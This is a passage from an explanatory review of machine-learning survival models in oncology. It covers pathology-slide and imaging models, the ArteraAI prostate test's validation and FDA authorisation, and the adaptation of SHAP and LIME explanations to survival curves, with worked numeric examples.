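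Here hₖ is the vector of patch k, and K is the number of patches. A small network calculates the score sₖ from hₖ. In the basic version, sₖ = wᵀtanh(Vhₖ). The network takes weighted sums of the numbers in hₖ, with weights V, squeezes each sum to between −1 and 1 with tanh, and takes a weighted sum of the results, with weights w. The exponentials make the attention weights aₖ positive, and the division makes them add up to 1.

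An invented slide with three patches and vectors of two numbers shows the effect:

| Patch | Vector h | Score s | Attention weight a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Densely packed tumour cells | (0.9, 0.2) | 2 | 0.67 |
| Normal tissue | (0.1, 0.1) | 0 | 0.09 |
| Immune cells | (0.3, 0.8) | 1 | 0.24 |

The pooled vector z is (0.68, 0.34), compared with (0.43, 0.37) for a plain average. A survival output layer turns z into a risk score f. If f = 1.5z₁ − z₂, the score is 0.68 with attention and 0.28 with the plain average. In a Cox-type model, these scores correspond to hazards of 2.0 and 1.3 times the baseline.

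Training adjusts the output layer and the scoring network together to reduce the survival loss, without labels for which patches matter. A type of tissue therefore gets more weight if that improves the predictions. Developers often leave the encoder unchanged, because a few hundred deaths are too few to retrain a network with hundreds of millions of parameters.

The output layer can also give a probability for each time interval, as in DeepHit and *ASMIL*. This design is convenient for pathology slides because the software can calculate an interval likelihood for one patient at a time, whereas the Cox loss requires it to process many patients together.

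Attention pooling ignores where the patches lie. Rearranging them leaves z unchanged, so the model can't distinguish immune cells that have entered a tumour from those some distance away, unless a single patch shows both. *Spatial Blindness in Whole-Slide Multiple Instance Learning* (2026) compares pooling methods on five cancers from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection. The C-index for basic attention pooling ranged from 0.57 for clear-cell kidney cancer to 0.71 for papillary kidney cancer. The best of six later methods reached 0.73 and 0.81 on those two cancers, but only 0.62 on lung adenocarcinoma, where basic attention pooling had 0.59. The paper also proposes a new method, so its results call for the same caution as other developers' comparisons.

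### How well slides predict survival

Gustafsson, Boissin and colleagues (2026) ran a more independent test in *Benchmarking Pathology Foundation Models for Breast Cancer Survival Prediction*. They compared 13 encoders in the same pipeline, training the survival models on 2,315 Swedish patients and testing them on 3,119 patients from two other Swedish cohorts. The main endpoint was recurrence or death from any cause, which occurred in 615 of the test patients. For pooling, they used PANTHER rather than attention. PANTHER summarises a slide by comparing its patches with a set of typical tissue patterns.

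The best encoder, H-optimus-1, had a C-index of 0.678 (95% confidence interval 0.656 to 0.700). An encoder trained on ordinary photographs had 0.612. The recent pathology encoders performed similarly, with overlapping confidence intervals. One with 86 million weights scored 0.676, almost the same as H-optimus-1, which has 1.1 billion. The number of patients with known outcomes mattered more than the choice of encoder. When Gustafsson and colleagues trained the survival model on a tenth of the patients, the C-index with H-optimus-1 fell from 0.674 to 0.578, a larger drop than switching to the encoder trained on photographs caused.

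For comparison, the Cox model of McLernon and colleagues had a C-index of 0.65 for the same kind of endpoint, using only tumour size, affected lymph nodes and grade. The two figures don't show which model is better, because the patients differ. The German women on whom the Cox model was tested all had affected nodes, which probably made them harder to rank. Still, the slide alone doesn't appear to predict much better than three routine variables. Measuring what the slide adds would require fitting one model with the routine variables and another that also includes the slide score, then testing both on the same patients.

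Results for the same foundation model can also vary widely between hospitals. BRAVE, a breast cancer encoder described in *A Breast Vision Pathology Foundation Model for Real-world Clinical Utility* (2026), predicted overall survival after surgery with a C-index of 0.829 in one external cohort and 0.622 in another. The gap could come from a different mix of patients or from a small number of deaths.

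### CT and MRI scans

Radiomics is the older way of turning a scan into variables. A radiologist or a program outlines the tumour, and software applies fixed formulas to the region inside. Some formulas measure shape, such as volume or roundness. Others measure brightness, or texture, which is how brightness changes from one point to the next. Suppose four points in a row have brightness values of 10, 10, 70 and 70 in one tumour and 10, 70, 10 and 70 in another. Both rows have a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 30, but a texture feature can distinguish them because the average difference between neighbours is 20 in the first and 60 in the second.

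Radiomics software can produce hundreds of such features. Researchers usually select a few and enter them into a Cox model or a random survival forest like any other variables. When there are many more features than events, some will correlate with survival by chance, so testing on new patients is essential. The feature values also depend on where the outline was drawn.

A neural network can learn its own features instead. A CT scan of 200 slices, each 512 by 512 pixels, has about 52 million points, roughly 1% of the slide described above. Developers can crop the scan around the tumour and feed the resulting block to a network, or encode the slices separately and pool them with the attention formula. The learned features can capture patterns that nobody has written a formula for, including patterns in the tissue around the tumour. But these features have no names, and learning them requires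 data from more patients.

Liver cancer has some of the more encouraging radiomics results. Eskandar (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in hepatology*, cites a meta-analysis of ten studies with 1,929 patients, in which radiomics predicted early recurrence after surgery with a pooled AUC of 0.88 and outperformed clinical models. The sensitivity was 0.79 and the specificity 0.83, so if 30 of 100 patients had an early recurrence, the test would flag about 24 of them and about 12 of the other 70. But early recurrence is a yes-or-no outcome, so the AUC doesn't show whether radiomics can distinguish a patient who relapses after two months from one who relapses after ten.

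Reported figures for prostate cancer are similarly high. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Conventional Methods for NCCN Risk Stratification*, a systematic review, gives AUCs of roughly 0.85 to 0.95 for models that use MRI or PET scans and 0.70 to 0.80 for conventional tools. These AUCs are not comparable with the C-indices for survival, because many of the models predict whether the cancer has already grown through the prostate capsule or reached the lymph nodes, and detecting existing spread is a different task from forecasting events years later.

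Image models are also useful in transplantation, but there is less evidence that they predict survival there. Of the 75 liver studies in Eskandar's review, 30 deal with imaging and ten with transplantation. The imaging results include one transplant example, a network that outlines the liver on CT scans of 191 living donors. Its estimates of the right lobe's volume agreed almost perfectly with manual measurements (R² up to 0.996). These estimates help surgeons plan the operation, but they don't predict how long the graft will last.

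The patch-and-pool method would also work on a donor kidney biopsy, with graft failure as the outcome, provided the slide was ready before the transplant team had to accept or decline the kidney. Researchers would have to measure the method's added value against a pathologist's report on the same biopsy.

### Clinical text

Langbein, Koenen and Wright (2025) point out in *Gradient-based Explanations for Deep Learning Survival Models* that text is a less common input for survival models than tables or images. There are three main ways to use text. An invented clinic note might read: "Now needs help with dressing. Has lost 6 kg since March. CT shows no liver metastases. Does not want more chemotherapy."

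One option is to have a program or a language model extract structured fields from the note, such as weight loss (6 kg) and liver metastases (no), which then go into an ordinary survival model. A person can check each field against the note. A crude keyword search would find "liver metastases" and wrongly record them as present. Extraction also loses anything the researcher has not defined a field for, such as the patient's need for help with dressing.

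Document embeddings avoid having to choose columns. A language model converts the whole note into a vector, much as a patch encoder does with tissue, and a survival output layer turns the vector into a risk score. If a patient's record is too long for the model, software can split it into passages and pool their vectors with the attention formula. The output layer still needs patients with known outcomes for training. No single number in the vector stands for weight loss or frailty.

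A user can also give a language model the note and ask directly for the probability that the patient will be alive in a year. This requires no survival data for training. But the model has not been fitted to event rates at any particular hospital, so its probabilities may be badly calibrated even if it ranks patients well. Rewording the question may also change the answer. Separate questions about one and two years could even produce a higher probability of survival at two years than at one, which is logically impossible. A researcher can avoid this inconsistency by entering the one-year answer as a variable in a Cox model and estimating the baseline hazard from local patients.

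Notes can add information on symptoms, daily functioning and the patient's wishes, which stage, age and blood results cover poorly. They may also record a surgeon's impression that a patient looks frail. However, notes also contain the doctor's own prognosis, either stated or implied by decisions such as a hospice referral. A model that uses this information may predict death accurately without adding anything to what the doctor already believed. A discharge summary written after an operation can also mention complications that nobody knew about beforehand, so a fair test would use only notes written before the landmark. It would also compare the model with one that uses the same patients' stage, age and laboratory values.

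### Combining images, text and tables

In early fusion, the developer joins the data before the model makes a prediction. Esteva and colleagues added six clinical variables to the 128 image numbers and gave all 134 to a boosted-tree model. Langbein, Koenen and Wright use neural networks to predict brain cancer survival from slide images and tabular data together. Because a single model receives all the data, it can learn combinations, for example that a tissue pattern matters only in small tumours.

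In late fusion, each data source has its own model, and a final formula combines the models' risk scores. The developer can train each model on all the patients who have that type of data, even if they lack the other types. But a simple weighted sum of the scores can't represent interactions between sources, such as when the risk associated with a tissue pattern depends on tumour size.

Late fusion makes a missing source easier, though not trivial, to handle. Suppose the combined score is 0.6 times the slide score plus 0.5 times the clinical score, and that both are zero for an average patient. A patient with a slide score of 1.0 and a clinical score of 0.4 has a combined score of 0.8 and a hazard 2.2 times the average. If the slide is missing and the software enters zero, the combined score falls to 0.2 and the hazard to 1.2 times the average. That is probably too low, because patients with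 high clinical scores tend to have higher slide scores. A model fitted to the clinical score alone would give it a larger coefficient, perhaps 0.8, which would put this patient's hazard at 1.4 times the average.

An early-fusion model needs a value for every input. Developers can estimate missing values, or hide one data source at random during training so that the model learns to work without it. Many leave out patients with incomplete data. In the five trials that Esteva and colleagues used, 5,654 of 7,764 eligible men had usable slides. The model may perform differently in the other men if the reasons for a missing slide, such as a very small biopsy, are related to the outcome.

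Few models that combine pathology slides with molecular data, such as gene activity, have been tested in new patients. *Machine learning-based multimodal prognostic models integrating pathology images and high-throughput omic data* (2025) reviewed 48 studies of such models, with reported C-indices from 0.550 to 0.857. Only five studies externally validated the combined model, with C-indices from 0.583 to 0.778, and seven examined whether using the model would lead to better decisions.

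### The ArteraAI prostate test

The ArteraAI test, from the American company Artera, is one of the few image-based survival tools in clinical use. It was developed from the model of Esteva and colleagues, several of whom worked for Artera. They trained the model on data from 80% of the 5,654 men, all of whom had received radiotherapy, and tested it on the other 20%. The model predicted yes-or-no outcomes, such as metastasis within five years, and they accounted for censoring and competing events when calculating its AUC.

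They compared it with the risk groups of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), an American body that publishes treatment guidelines. These groups sort men into low, intermediate and high risk by three variables: PSA (a protein measured in the blood), tumour stage and the Gleason score, which is a pathologist's grade. Artera's *PCF Scientific Retreat Poster 2023* (2023) gives the AUCs for different sets of inputs:

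| Inputs | Metastasis, 5 years | Death from prostate cancer, 10 years | Death from any cause, 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCCN risk groups | 0.735 | 0.677 | 0.585 |
| Images only | 0.779 | 0.766 | 0.587 |
| Images and the three NCCN variables | 0.827 | 0.761 | 0.615 |
| Images, NCCN variables, age and the two parts of the Gleason score | 0.837 | 0.765 | 0.652 |

The images alone predicted death from prostate cancer as well as the full model did, but they predicted death from any cause no better than the NCCN groups. Most of the improvement in predicting death from any cause came with the clinical variables. Age is the likely reason, since older men often die of other causes.

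The table has no row for the six clinical variables alone, so it can't show how much the images add. The NCCN groups are a weak substitute because they discard detail. Two men with PSA levels of 10.5 and 19.5 are in the same group if their other results match, whereas the full model uses the exact values. Some of the gain from 0.735 to 0.837 may therefore come from better use of the clinical data. Esteva and colleagues also chose the test set so that the NCCN groups would have an AUC between 0.70 and 0.75 for metastasis, the range in earlier publications. This keeps the comparator's performance typical, but the test set is no longer a purely random sample.

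A British validation is stronger evidence. Stewart, Limb and Tovey applied a later version to 1,794 men from CHHiP, a radiotherapy trial with a median follow-up of 14.3 years. UroToday's *ASCO GU 2026* (2026) reports that the algorithm was locked, so the researchers could not adjust it to the new patients. They added its score to Cox models that already contained age and a standard risk grouping, either the NCCN groups or the Cambridge Prognostic Groups recommended in the UK:

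| Endpoint (number of events) | Standard grouping | C-index with grouping and age | C-index after adding the ArteraAI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrence (426) | Cambridge | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Recurrence (426) | NCCN | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Distant metastasis (121) | Cambridge | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Distant metastasis (121) | NCCN | 0.61 | 0.72 |

All four gains were statistically significant and larger than most of the differences between machine learning and regression on tabular data. They were smaller against the Cambridge groups, which ranked patients better to begin with. This version's score also includes age, tumour stage and PSA, so the image accounts for only part of each gain. The figures do not measure calibration.

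The NCCN endorsed the test in 2024, according to *Optimizing clinical risk stratification of localized prostate cancer*. On 31 July 2025 the FDA, the US medical device regulator, authorised the ArteraAI Prostate software through its De Novo route for new types of device and placed it in class II, the middle of three risk classes. The software estimates the ten-year risks of metastasis and of death from prostate cancer. Doctors may use it for men aged 55 or older whose cancer has not spread and who are candidates for curative treatment or active surveillance.

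The authorised software is not the version tested in CHHiP. It uses only slide images, and according to the FDA's decision summary, any clinical data a laboratory enters appear in the printed report but do not affect the result. Artera separately sells the version that combines images with clinical data, as a laboratory-developed test that the De Novo authorisation doesn't cover. The C-indices from CHHiP therefore may not hold for the authorised device.

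In the FDA's main clinical study of 886 men, the ten-year risk of metastasis was 28.1% in the high-risk category, 3.3% in the low-risk category and 8.1% overall. The categories separate patients by risk, but these figures don't measure how much the categories add to PSA, stage and Gleason score. "Low risk" may also mean different things for different groups of patients. In that category, the risk was 9.0% for African American men and 2.9% for others, though the study included only 72 African American men.

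A related product for breast cancer does combine slide images with age, tumour size and lymph node status. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* reports that, among 1,271 patients, the ten-year risk of metastasis was 16.6% in the high-risk group and 2.8% in the low-risk group. Tumour size and lymph node status predict metastasis on their own, so this difference can't be credited to the images.

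The first nationwide registry set up to study whether the prostate test improves care has only begun. Imaging Technology News' *First Patient Enrolled in DIRECT-AI Registry for Prostate Cancer Study* (2026) reported in August that a urology practice in San Antonio had enrolled the first patient.

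## How SHAP and LIME are adapted to survival predictions

SHAP and LIME each explain one prediction of a trained model. LIME fits a simple model to the complex model's outputs for inputs similar to one patient's and reports the simple model's coefficients. SHAP takes the difference between the patient's prediction and the average prediction and divides it among the patient's variables. Both methods were designed to explain a single number, such as the probability of a complication. A survival model outputs a curve, so an explanation has to cover many time points or reduce the curve to one number.

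The methods are easier to compare on an invented model with two yes/no risk factors, diabetes and smoking. Half of the patients have diabetes, half smoke, and the two factors are independent. Each factor doubles the hazard, and the baseline cumulative hazard at one year is 0.1.

| Risk factors | Share of patients | Cumulative hazard at one year | One-year survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1/4 | 0.1 | 0.905 |
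| One | 1/2 | 0.2 | 0.819 |
| Both | 1/4 | 0.4 | 0.670 |
| Average | | | 0.803 |

### Explaining a single number

The simplest approach is to reduce the predicted survival curve to one number, such as survival at a chosen time, the median survival time or a risk score, and apply ordinary SHAP or LIME to it. By default, the *ranger_surv.unify* function in the R package treeshap explains the summed cumulative hazard that a random survival forest uses to rank patients.

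Explaining a single score instead of the whole survival curve loses little for a Cox model or DeepSurv, because the score f(x) contains everything that distinguishes two patients. In a random survival forest or DeepHit, however, two patients' predicted curves can cross. Suppose a model predicts that a leukaemia patient has an 80% chance of surviving one year with a stem-cell transplant and 90% without it, but a 60% chance of surviving five years with it and 40% without. An explanation of one-year survival would show the transplant lowering the prediction, while an explanation of five-year survival would show it raising the prediction. A score that covers the whole period could give the transplant almost no weight, although it changes the prediction at nearly every time point.

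In their 2024 review, Langbein and colleagues describe two more elaborate shortcuts. Alabdallah and colleagues group the predicted survival curves by shape, train a classifier to assign patients to the groups, and apply SHAP to the classifier, so the attributions describe the classifier rather than the survival model. Median-SHAP explains a predicted survival time and uses medians where SHAP uses averages, because a few very long survival times can pull an average far from what is typical. As a result, the attributions no longer add up to the difference they are supposed to explain.

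### SurvLIME

Kovalev, Utkin and Kasimov (2020), in *SurvLIME*, adapted LIME by using a Cox model as the simple model. The software creates many artificial patients by slightly altering the real patient's values. It runs the complex model on each of them to get a cumulative hazard curve, and then looks for the Cox coefficients b that reproduce these curves most closely. It does this by minimising

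Σₖ wₖ Σⱼ [ln Hⱼ(xₖ) − ln H₀ⱼ − b·xₖ]² Δtⱼ.

Here xₖ is an artificial patient, Hⱼ(xₖ) is the complex model's cumulative hazard in time interval j, H₀ⱼ is a baseline cumulative hazard, and Δtⱼ is the length of the interval. The weight wₖ is larger for artificial patients who are more like the real patient. Taking logarithms turns the Cox model's multiplications into additions, so the problem becomes a weighted linear regression, which is quick to solve.

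In the two-factor example, each factor raises the logarithm of the cumulative hazard by ln 2. With the correct baseline, SurvLIME therefore gives diabetes and smoking a coefficient of 0.69 each, or a hazard ratio of 2.

On real data, the explanation depends on several choices made by the analyst or the software, including the width of the neighbourhood. Kovalev and colleagues drew 1,000 points from a sphere of radius 0.5 and weighted each by 1 − √(d/0.5), where d is its distance from the patient. A point at distance 0.125 has a weight of one half, and a point at the edge has a weight of zero. If age is measured in years and not rescaled, this sphere covers only six months on either side of the patient's age. A forest's prediction changes only where a patient crosses one of its splits, so a narrow neighbourhood can miss the effect of age entirely. A wide neighbourhood includes patients who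 are quite different from the one being explained.

The explanation also depends on how the artificial patients are sampled. In *SurvLIMEpy*, Pachón-García, Hernández-Pérez and colleagues (2023) draw them from a normal distribution that narrows as the dataset grows. With five variables, their formula gives a width of 0.44 standard deviations for 900 patients and 0.26 for 100,000. They also repeated the explanation 100 times for each test patient, changing only the random draw. The coefficients were close to the true ones on average but varied much more in the worst runs. Their software can average over several draws, with ten as the default.

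Methods also differ in how they measure the distance between two curves. In *SurvLIME-Inf*, Utkin, Kovalev and Kasimov (2020) replaced the squared differences with the largest difference at any time, and reported better results when the training set was very small. With this measure, a single badly fitted time point can determine the coefficients.

Even the original measure treats a doubling of the cumulative hazard H from 0.01 to 0.02 like a doubling from 1 to 2, although the first lowers survival from 99% to 98% and the second from 37% to 14%. Kovalev and colleagues correct for this by multiplying each squared difference by (H/ln H)². But ln H is zero when H is 1, so this weight is undefined at a predicted survival of 37% and very large close to it, and a few artificial patients near that level can dominate the fit.

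A less obvious problem is that Kovalev and colleagues use the Nelson-Aalen estimate for the whole dataset as the baseline, which describes a mixed group of patients rather than one whose variables are all zero. The formula has no intercept to absorb the difference. In the two-factor example, this estimate is about 0.22 at one year instead of 0.1. If the four combinations of risk factors have equal weight and the analyst leaves out the (H/ln H)² correction, the best-fitting coefficient for each factor falls from 0.69 to 0.17. That corresponds to a hazard ratio of 1.19, although each factor doubles the hazard in the model. Langbein and colleagues note in their review that later software such as the R package survex uses the Breslow estimator, which avoids this error.

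SurvLIME also gives each variable one coefficient for the whole follow-up, so it can't show that a transplant is harmful early and beneficial later. *SurvBeX* (2023) points out that hazards may not be proportional even in a small neighbourhood, and replaces the Cox model with the Beran estimator, which builds a survival curve by giving more weight to similar patients.

Kovalev and colleagues tested SurvLIME mainly on simulated data. In the most informative test, they generated two groups of patients with different true coefficients and trained one Cox model on both. SurvLIME's coefficients were close to the trained model's, with errors of 0.023 and 0.014 in the two groups, but further from the true coefficients, with errors of 0.089 and 0.065. SurvLIME had accurately explained a model that fit neither group well. Langbein and colleagues object that such simulations mostly show that the optimisation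 works, since all the data came from Cox models. When Kovalev and colleagues explained random survival forests trained on 10 to 40 patients, the important variables were different for every training set.

### SurvSHAP(t)

*SurvSHAP(t)* (Krzyziński, Baniecki and colleagues, 2022) calculates SHAP attributions at every time point, which gives each variable a curve over time. The attributions are based on Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. Here, each variable's Shapley value is its share of the difference between the patient's predicted survival and the average prediction.

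Let v(t, M) be the average predicted survival at time t when the variables in the set M have the patient's values and all the others take values from a reference population. With p variables in total, the attribution of variable j is

φⱼ(t) = Σ_M [|M|! (p − |M| − 1)! / p!] × [v(t, M and j) − v(t, M)].

The sum runs over every set M that does not contain j, including the empty set. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the variables in which exactly the variables in M come before j. The second is the change in the prediction when j becomes known. An attribution is therefore the average of this change over all the orders in which the variables could become known.

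For the patient with both risk factors, the prediction is the average, 0.803, when neither factor is known. Once we know that the patient has diabetes, it is the average of 0.819 and 0.670, which is 0.745. Once we also know that the patient smokes, it is 0.670. In this order, diabetes contributes −0.059 and smoking −0.074 (calculated before rounding). In the opposite order, smoking contributes −0.059 and diabetes −0.074. Each factor's attribution is the average of its two contributions, −0.066.

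A patient who has diabetes but doesn't smoke has SHAP attributions of −0.051 for diabetes and +0.066 for not smoking. Not smoking counts in the patient's favour because half of the reference population smokes. SurvLIME's coefficient of 0.69 describes how the prediction would change if the patient's value changed, whereas a SHAP attribution measures how far the patient's actual value moves the prediction from the average.

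The two attributions of −0.066 add up to −0.133, which is the gap between 0.670 and 0.803. This property is called local accuracy, and it holds at every time:

φ₁(t) + … + φ_p(t) = S(t|x) − average S(t).

Three other properties define Shapley values. Variables that make the same difference in every set get the same attribution, a variable that never makes a difference gets zero, and the attributions for the sum of two models are the sums of their separate attributions. These properties hold whether or not the model is right, so if the patient's true chance of surviving the year is 0.9, the attributions still add up to the model's 0.670. The attributions depend on the reference population and on whether the analyst explains survival or the hazard, particularly when variables interact.

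To rank the variables, Krzyziński and colleagues reduce each curve to one importance value:

ψⱼ = ∫ |φⱼ(t)| dt, from time 0 to the last event.

Suppose one variable has an attribution of −0.10 for two years and +0.10 for the next two, while another has −0.10 for all four years. Integrating the absolute values gives both an importance of 0.4, so they rank equally. Integrating the signed values instead gives 0 and −0.4, which are the variables' contributions, in years, to the expected survival time within the first four years. The importance value helps identify variables that matter at some point, but a reader needs the curves to see when they matter and in which direction.

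### SurvSHAP(t) compared with SurvLIME

Krzyziński and colleagues first checked whether the curves reveal effects that change over time. They simulated 1,000 patients with five variables, one of which lowered the hazard at first and raised it later, and trained a random survival forest and a Cox model. They then counted the patients in whom a variable's attribution was positive for more than 5% of the period and negative for more than 5%. The variable with the changing effect met this criterion in 95% of patients with the forest and in none with the Cox model. However, the forest's attributions for a variable of pure noise also changed sign in 48% of patients, probably because they were close to zero, so a change of sign means little unless the attribution is also large.

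The comparison with SurvLIME reused the simulation design of Kovalev and colleagues, with two datasets of 1,000 patients each and five variables, two of which mattered. A Cox model was trained on each dataset because its coefficients give a known ranking of the variables for every patient. Its predictions for the test patients were then explained, and agreement with the known ranking was measured by a rank correlation that gives more weight to the top of the ranking and equals 1 for perfect agreement.

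| Simulated dataset | SurvLIME | SurvSHAP(t) |
|---|---|---|
| Variables centred on zero | 0.763 | 0.917 |
| Variables centred on other values | 0.454 | 0.745 |

The known ranking was based on each coefficient multiplied by the patient's value for that variable. SurvLIME ranks variables this way too, so if anything the test favoured SurvLIME. SHAP measures values from the average rather than zero, which may be why SurvSHAP(t) also did worse on the second dataset.

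A random survival forest has no coefficients to compare explanations with, so Krzyziński and colleagues ranked its variables by how much shuffling each one among patients worsened the integrated Brier score. On the first dataset, SurvLIME's rankings for individual patients were close to random. On the second, SurvSHAP(t) put the most important variable first for 63 of 100 patients. This evidence is weaker than a comparison with coefficients, because the variable that matters most overall may not matter most for every patient.

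They also explained models fitted to data from 299 Pakistani patients with heart failure. For the forest, SurvSHAP(t) ranked either ejection fraction (how much of its blood the heart pumps out with each beat) or serum creatinine first for 260 patients, and shuffling ranked the same two variables highest. For the Cox model, SurvLIME most often ranked serum sodium first, although shuffling ranked it third from last. SurvLIME should do well here because the model being explained is itself a Cox model. It may have failed because sodium is close to 140 in nearly everyone, so multiplying it by even a small coefficient gives a large product.

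### What the calculation costs

An exact SHAP calculation has to consider every set of variables that could be treated as known, and p variables have 2^p such sets. Ten variables have 1,024 sets, so explaining one patient with 100 reference patients takes 102,400 predictions. Thirty variables have more than a billion sets. Langbein, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models*, consider exact computation feasible up to about ten variables. Many survival models output their whole curve at once, so the software can process all time points together, but Krzyziński and colleagues still list computing time as a practical limitation.

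Sampling avoids evaluating every possible set of known variables. In one version, the software draws random orders of the variables and, following each order, adds one variable at a time to the known set. For 30 variables, 200 random orders require evaluating 6,200 sets instead of about a billion. The attributions then contain random error, and halving it takes four times as many orders.

A second version, based on a method called KernelSHAP, runs a weighted regression of the predicted survival curves on which variables were known. A set with s known variables has the weight

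w = (p − 1) / [C(p, s) × s × (p − s)],

where C(p, s) is the number of sets of that size. With ten variables, a set with one known variable has 70 times the weight of a set with five, because the smallest and largest sets come closest to isolating the effect of one variable. Langbein, Baniecki and colleagues compared sampling methods on four datasets with 10 to 16 variables, including the attributions for pairs of variables. The regression was the most accurate, but it became unstable when they sampled only 64 sets. It needs more sets than there are attributions to estimate.

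*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) introduced TreeSHAP, an algorithm that calculates exact SHAP values for tree models much faster. When a split uses an unknown variable, TreeSHAP follows both branches and weights them by the share of training patients who went each way. It tracks all the sets of known variables together as it moves down the tree. This cuts the number of steps from roughly T × L × 2^p to T × L × D², where T is the number of trees, L the number of leaves per tree, p the number of variables and D the depth. For 500 trees with 50 leaves each, a depth of ten and 20 variables, that is 2.5 million steps instead of 26 billion. *GPUTreeShap* (2020) runs the same algorithm in parallel on graphics processors.

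Applying TreeSHAP to a survival forest takes an extra step because each leaf holds a curve rather than a single number. According to ModelOriented's *ranger surv.unify*, the treeshap package builds a separate tree model for each time point, so the computation grows with the number of time points. If the user wants to explain survival rather than the cumulative hazard, the code in treeshap's *R/unify_ranger_surv.R* first converts each leaf's curve to survival.

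The order of these steps changes the result. Suppose two trees give a patient cumulative hazards of 0.1 and 0.9. The forest averages them to 0.5 and predicts a survival of exp(−0.5), or 61%. Converting each hazard to a survival probability before averaging gives 66%. The attributions are exact for the 66%, not for the forest's prediction of 61%. Explaining the cumulative hazard instead avoids this discrepancy.

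### GradSHAP(t)

Neural networks offer a different way to save time, because software can quickly calculate their gradients, meaning how much the output changes when each input changes slightly. Langbein, Koenen and Wright use this in GradSHAP(t). The method draws a reference patient x̃ from the data and moves in a straight line from x̃ to the patient x. At several points on the line, it calculates the gradient of the prediction and multiplies it by the difference between the two patients:

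Rⱼ(t) = average of (xⱼ − x̃ⱼ) × ∂f(t | x̃ + α(x − x̃))/∂xⱼ.

The average is over many reference patients and random values of α between 0 and 1. Each gradient calculation covers all the variables, so explaining 100 patients with 50 reference patients and 25 points on each line takes 125,000 gradient calculations per time point, whether the model has ten variables or a thousand. Each calculation does take longer in a larger network.

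For the patient with both risk factors, GradSHAP(t) also gives −0.066 for each if the calculation is exact. For the patient with diabetes who doesn't smoke, it gives −0.050 for diabetes, compared with a Shapley value of −0.051. The results differ slightly because the line passes through impossible patients, such as one halfway between having and not having diabetes. Both methods have local accuracy, so adding up the attributions would not reveal the difference.

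Langbein, Koenen and Wright compared GradSHAP(t) with SurvSHAP(t) on simulated data for DeepSurv, DeepHit and CoxTime, a Cox-type network whose hazard ratios can change over time. They trained each network on 1,000 patients and explained its predictions for 100 others. They measured accuracy by how closely the attributions added up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction, using 20 or 30 variables (the appendix and the main text differ). GradSHAP(t) with 5, 25 or 50 points on each line was about as accurate as SurvSHAP(t), and its accuracy improved with more points.

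A speed comparison of SurvSHAP(t) and GradSHAP(t) used the median of 20 runs for each of five trained networks and varied the number of variables. The running time of SurvSHAP(t) rose steeply as variables were added. GradSHAP(t) was faster at every setting when there were many variables, and it was also faster with few variables when it used few points on each line.

Another test compared how the methods rank variables, using five variables of increasing importance and 300 test patients. GradSHAP(t) and SurvSHAP(t) gave nearly identical rankings that largely matched the true order, while SurvLIME's were much more mixed. These results support using GradSHAP(t) as a faster substitute for SurvSHAP(t) in neural networks. But its developers ran the tests themselves, and the simulated variables had no interactions, which makes a prediction easier to divide among the variables. GradSHAP(t) also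 needs a model with useful gradients. It can be applied to image networks, but it doesn't work for forests because their predictions are flat between splits.

In another simulation, the effect of one variable reversed during follow-up. The gradients showed the reversal in DeepHit and CoxTime but not in DeepSurv, which assumes that hazard ratios are constant over time, so an analyst who explained only DeepSurv would have missed it.

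### Repeated measurements

After a transplant, clinicians measure creatinine and other blood values at every visit, and a model can update its prediction each time. Two methods extend Shapley values to such models. *DynSHAP* (2026) treats each measurement at each visit as a separate variable. Four blood tests at six visits make 24 variables and nearly 17 million possible sets of variables, so the method relies on approximation. *DynSurvX* (2026) can treat a patient's whole history of one blood test as a single variable, which leaves 16 sets for four tests. It can also divide each history into periods to show whether recent or older values matter more.

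### Counterfactuals and partial dependence

Other methods change a patient's values and measure how the prediction changes. Kovalev and colleagues, in a separate paper that Langbein and colleagues review, look for a counterfactual, the smallest change in a patient's variables that would lengthen the predicted mean survival time by a chosen amount. The mean depends on the part of the survival curve beyond the end of follow-up, where there are few data. The method also can't handle categorical variables or check whether the altered patient could exist. Kovalev and colleagues suggest telling a patient, for example, that three tablets instead of one would have delayed the recurrence, but this treats a pattern in the model as the effect of a drug. Partial dependence sets one variable to the same value for every patient, averages the predicted curves and repeats this for other values. Individual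 conditional expectation curves show the same changes for each patient separately, which reveals differences that the average hides. Both can mislead when variables are strongly correlated, because they include combinations of values that rarely occur. Langbein and colleagues simulated 3,000 patients with two highly correlated variables that had strong, opposite effects on survival. Partial dependence showed only small effects for both. Accumulated local effects, which add up the changes in prediction over small steps among patients with similar values, recovered both effects.

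## Why the same prediction can have several correct explanations

An analyst using SHAP or LIME can choose whether to explain survival or the hazard, which patients to compare with, and how to treat correlated variables, though most software makes these choices by default. Two analysts who choose differently can get different attributions for the same patient and model without either making a mistake, because they have asked different questions.

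### Survival, hazard or log-hazard

In the two-factor model, diabetes and smoking each double the hazard, so predicted survival is exp(−H₀) with neither factor, exp(−2H₀) with one and exp(−4H₀) with both, where H₀ is the baseline cumulative hazard. The factors are interchangeable, so for a patient with both, SHAP attributes to each factor half of the gap between the patient's predicted survival and the average. At one year, when H₀ is 0.1, each attribution is −0.066. If the baseline hazard is constant, H₀ reaches 1 after ten years and 3 after thirty.

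| H₀ | Survival with neither, one or both factors | Average survival | Attribution of each factor | Pure interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.905, 0.819, 0.670 | 0.803 | −0.066 | −0.016 |
| 1 | 0.368, 0.135, 0.018 | 0.164 | −0.073 | +0.029 |
| 3 | 0.050, 0.002, 0.000 | 0.014 | −0.007 | +0.011 |

Each factor has a hazard ratio of 2 throughout. The attributions are tiny at thirty years only because the model predicts that almost everyone will have died by then. Krzyziński and colleagues offer a version that divides each attribution by the sum of their absolute values. This gives −0.5 for each factor at all three times, so a reader can no longer see that the difference in survival has nearly vanished by thirty years.

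On the log-hazard scale, the patient is ln 4 above the baseline and the average patient is ln 2 above it. Each factor gets half the difference, or 0.35, at every time.

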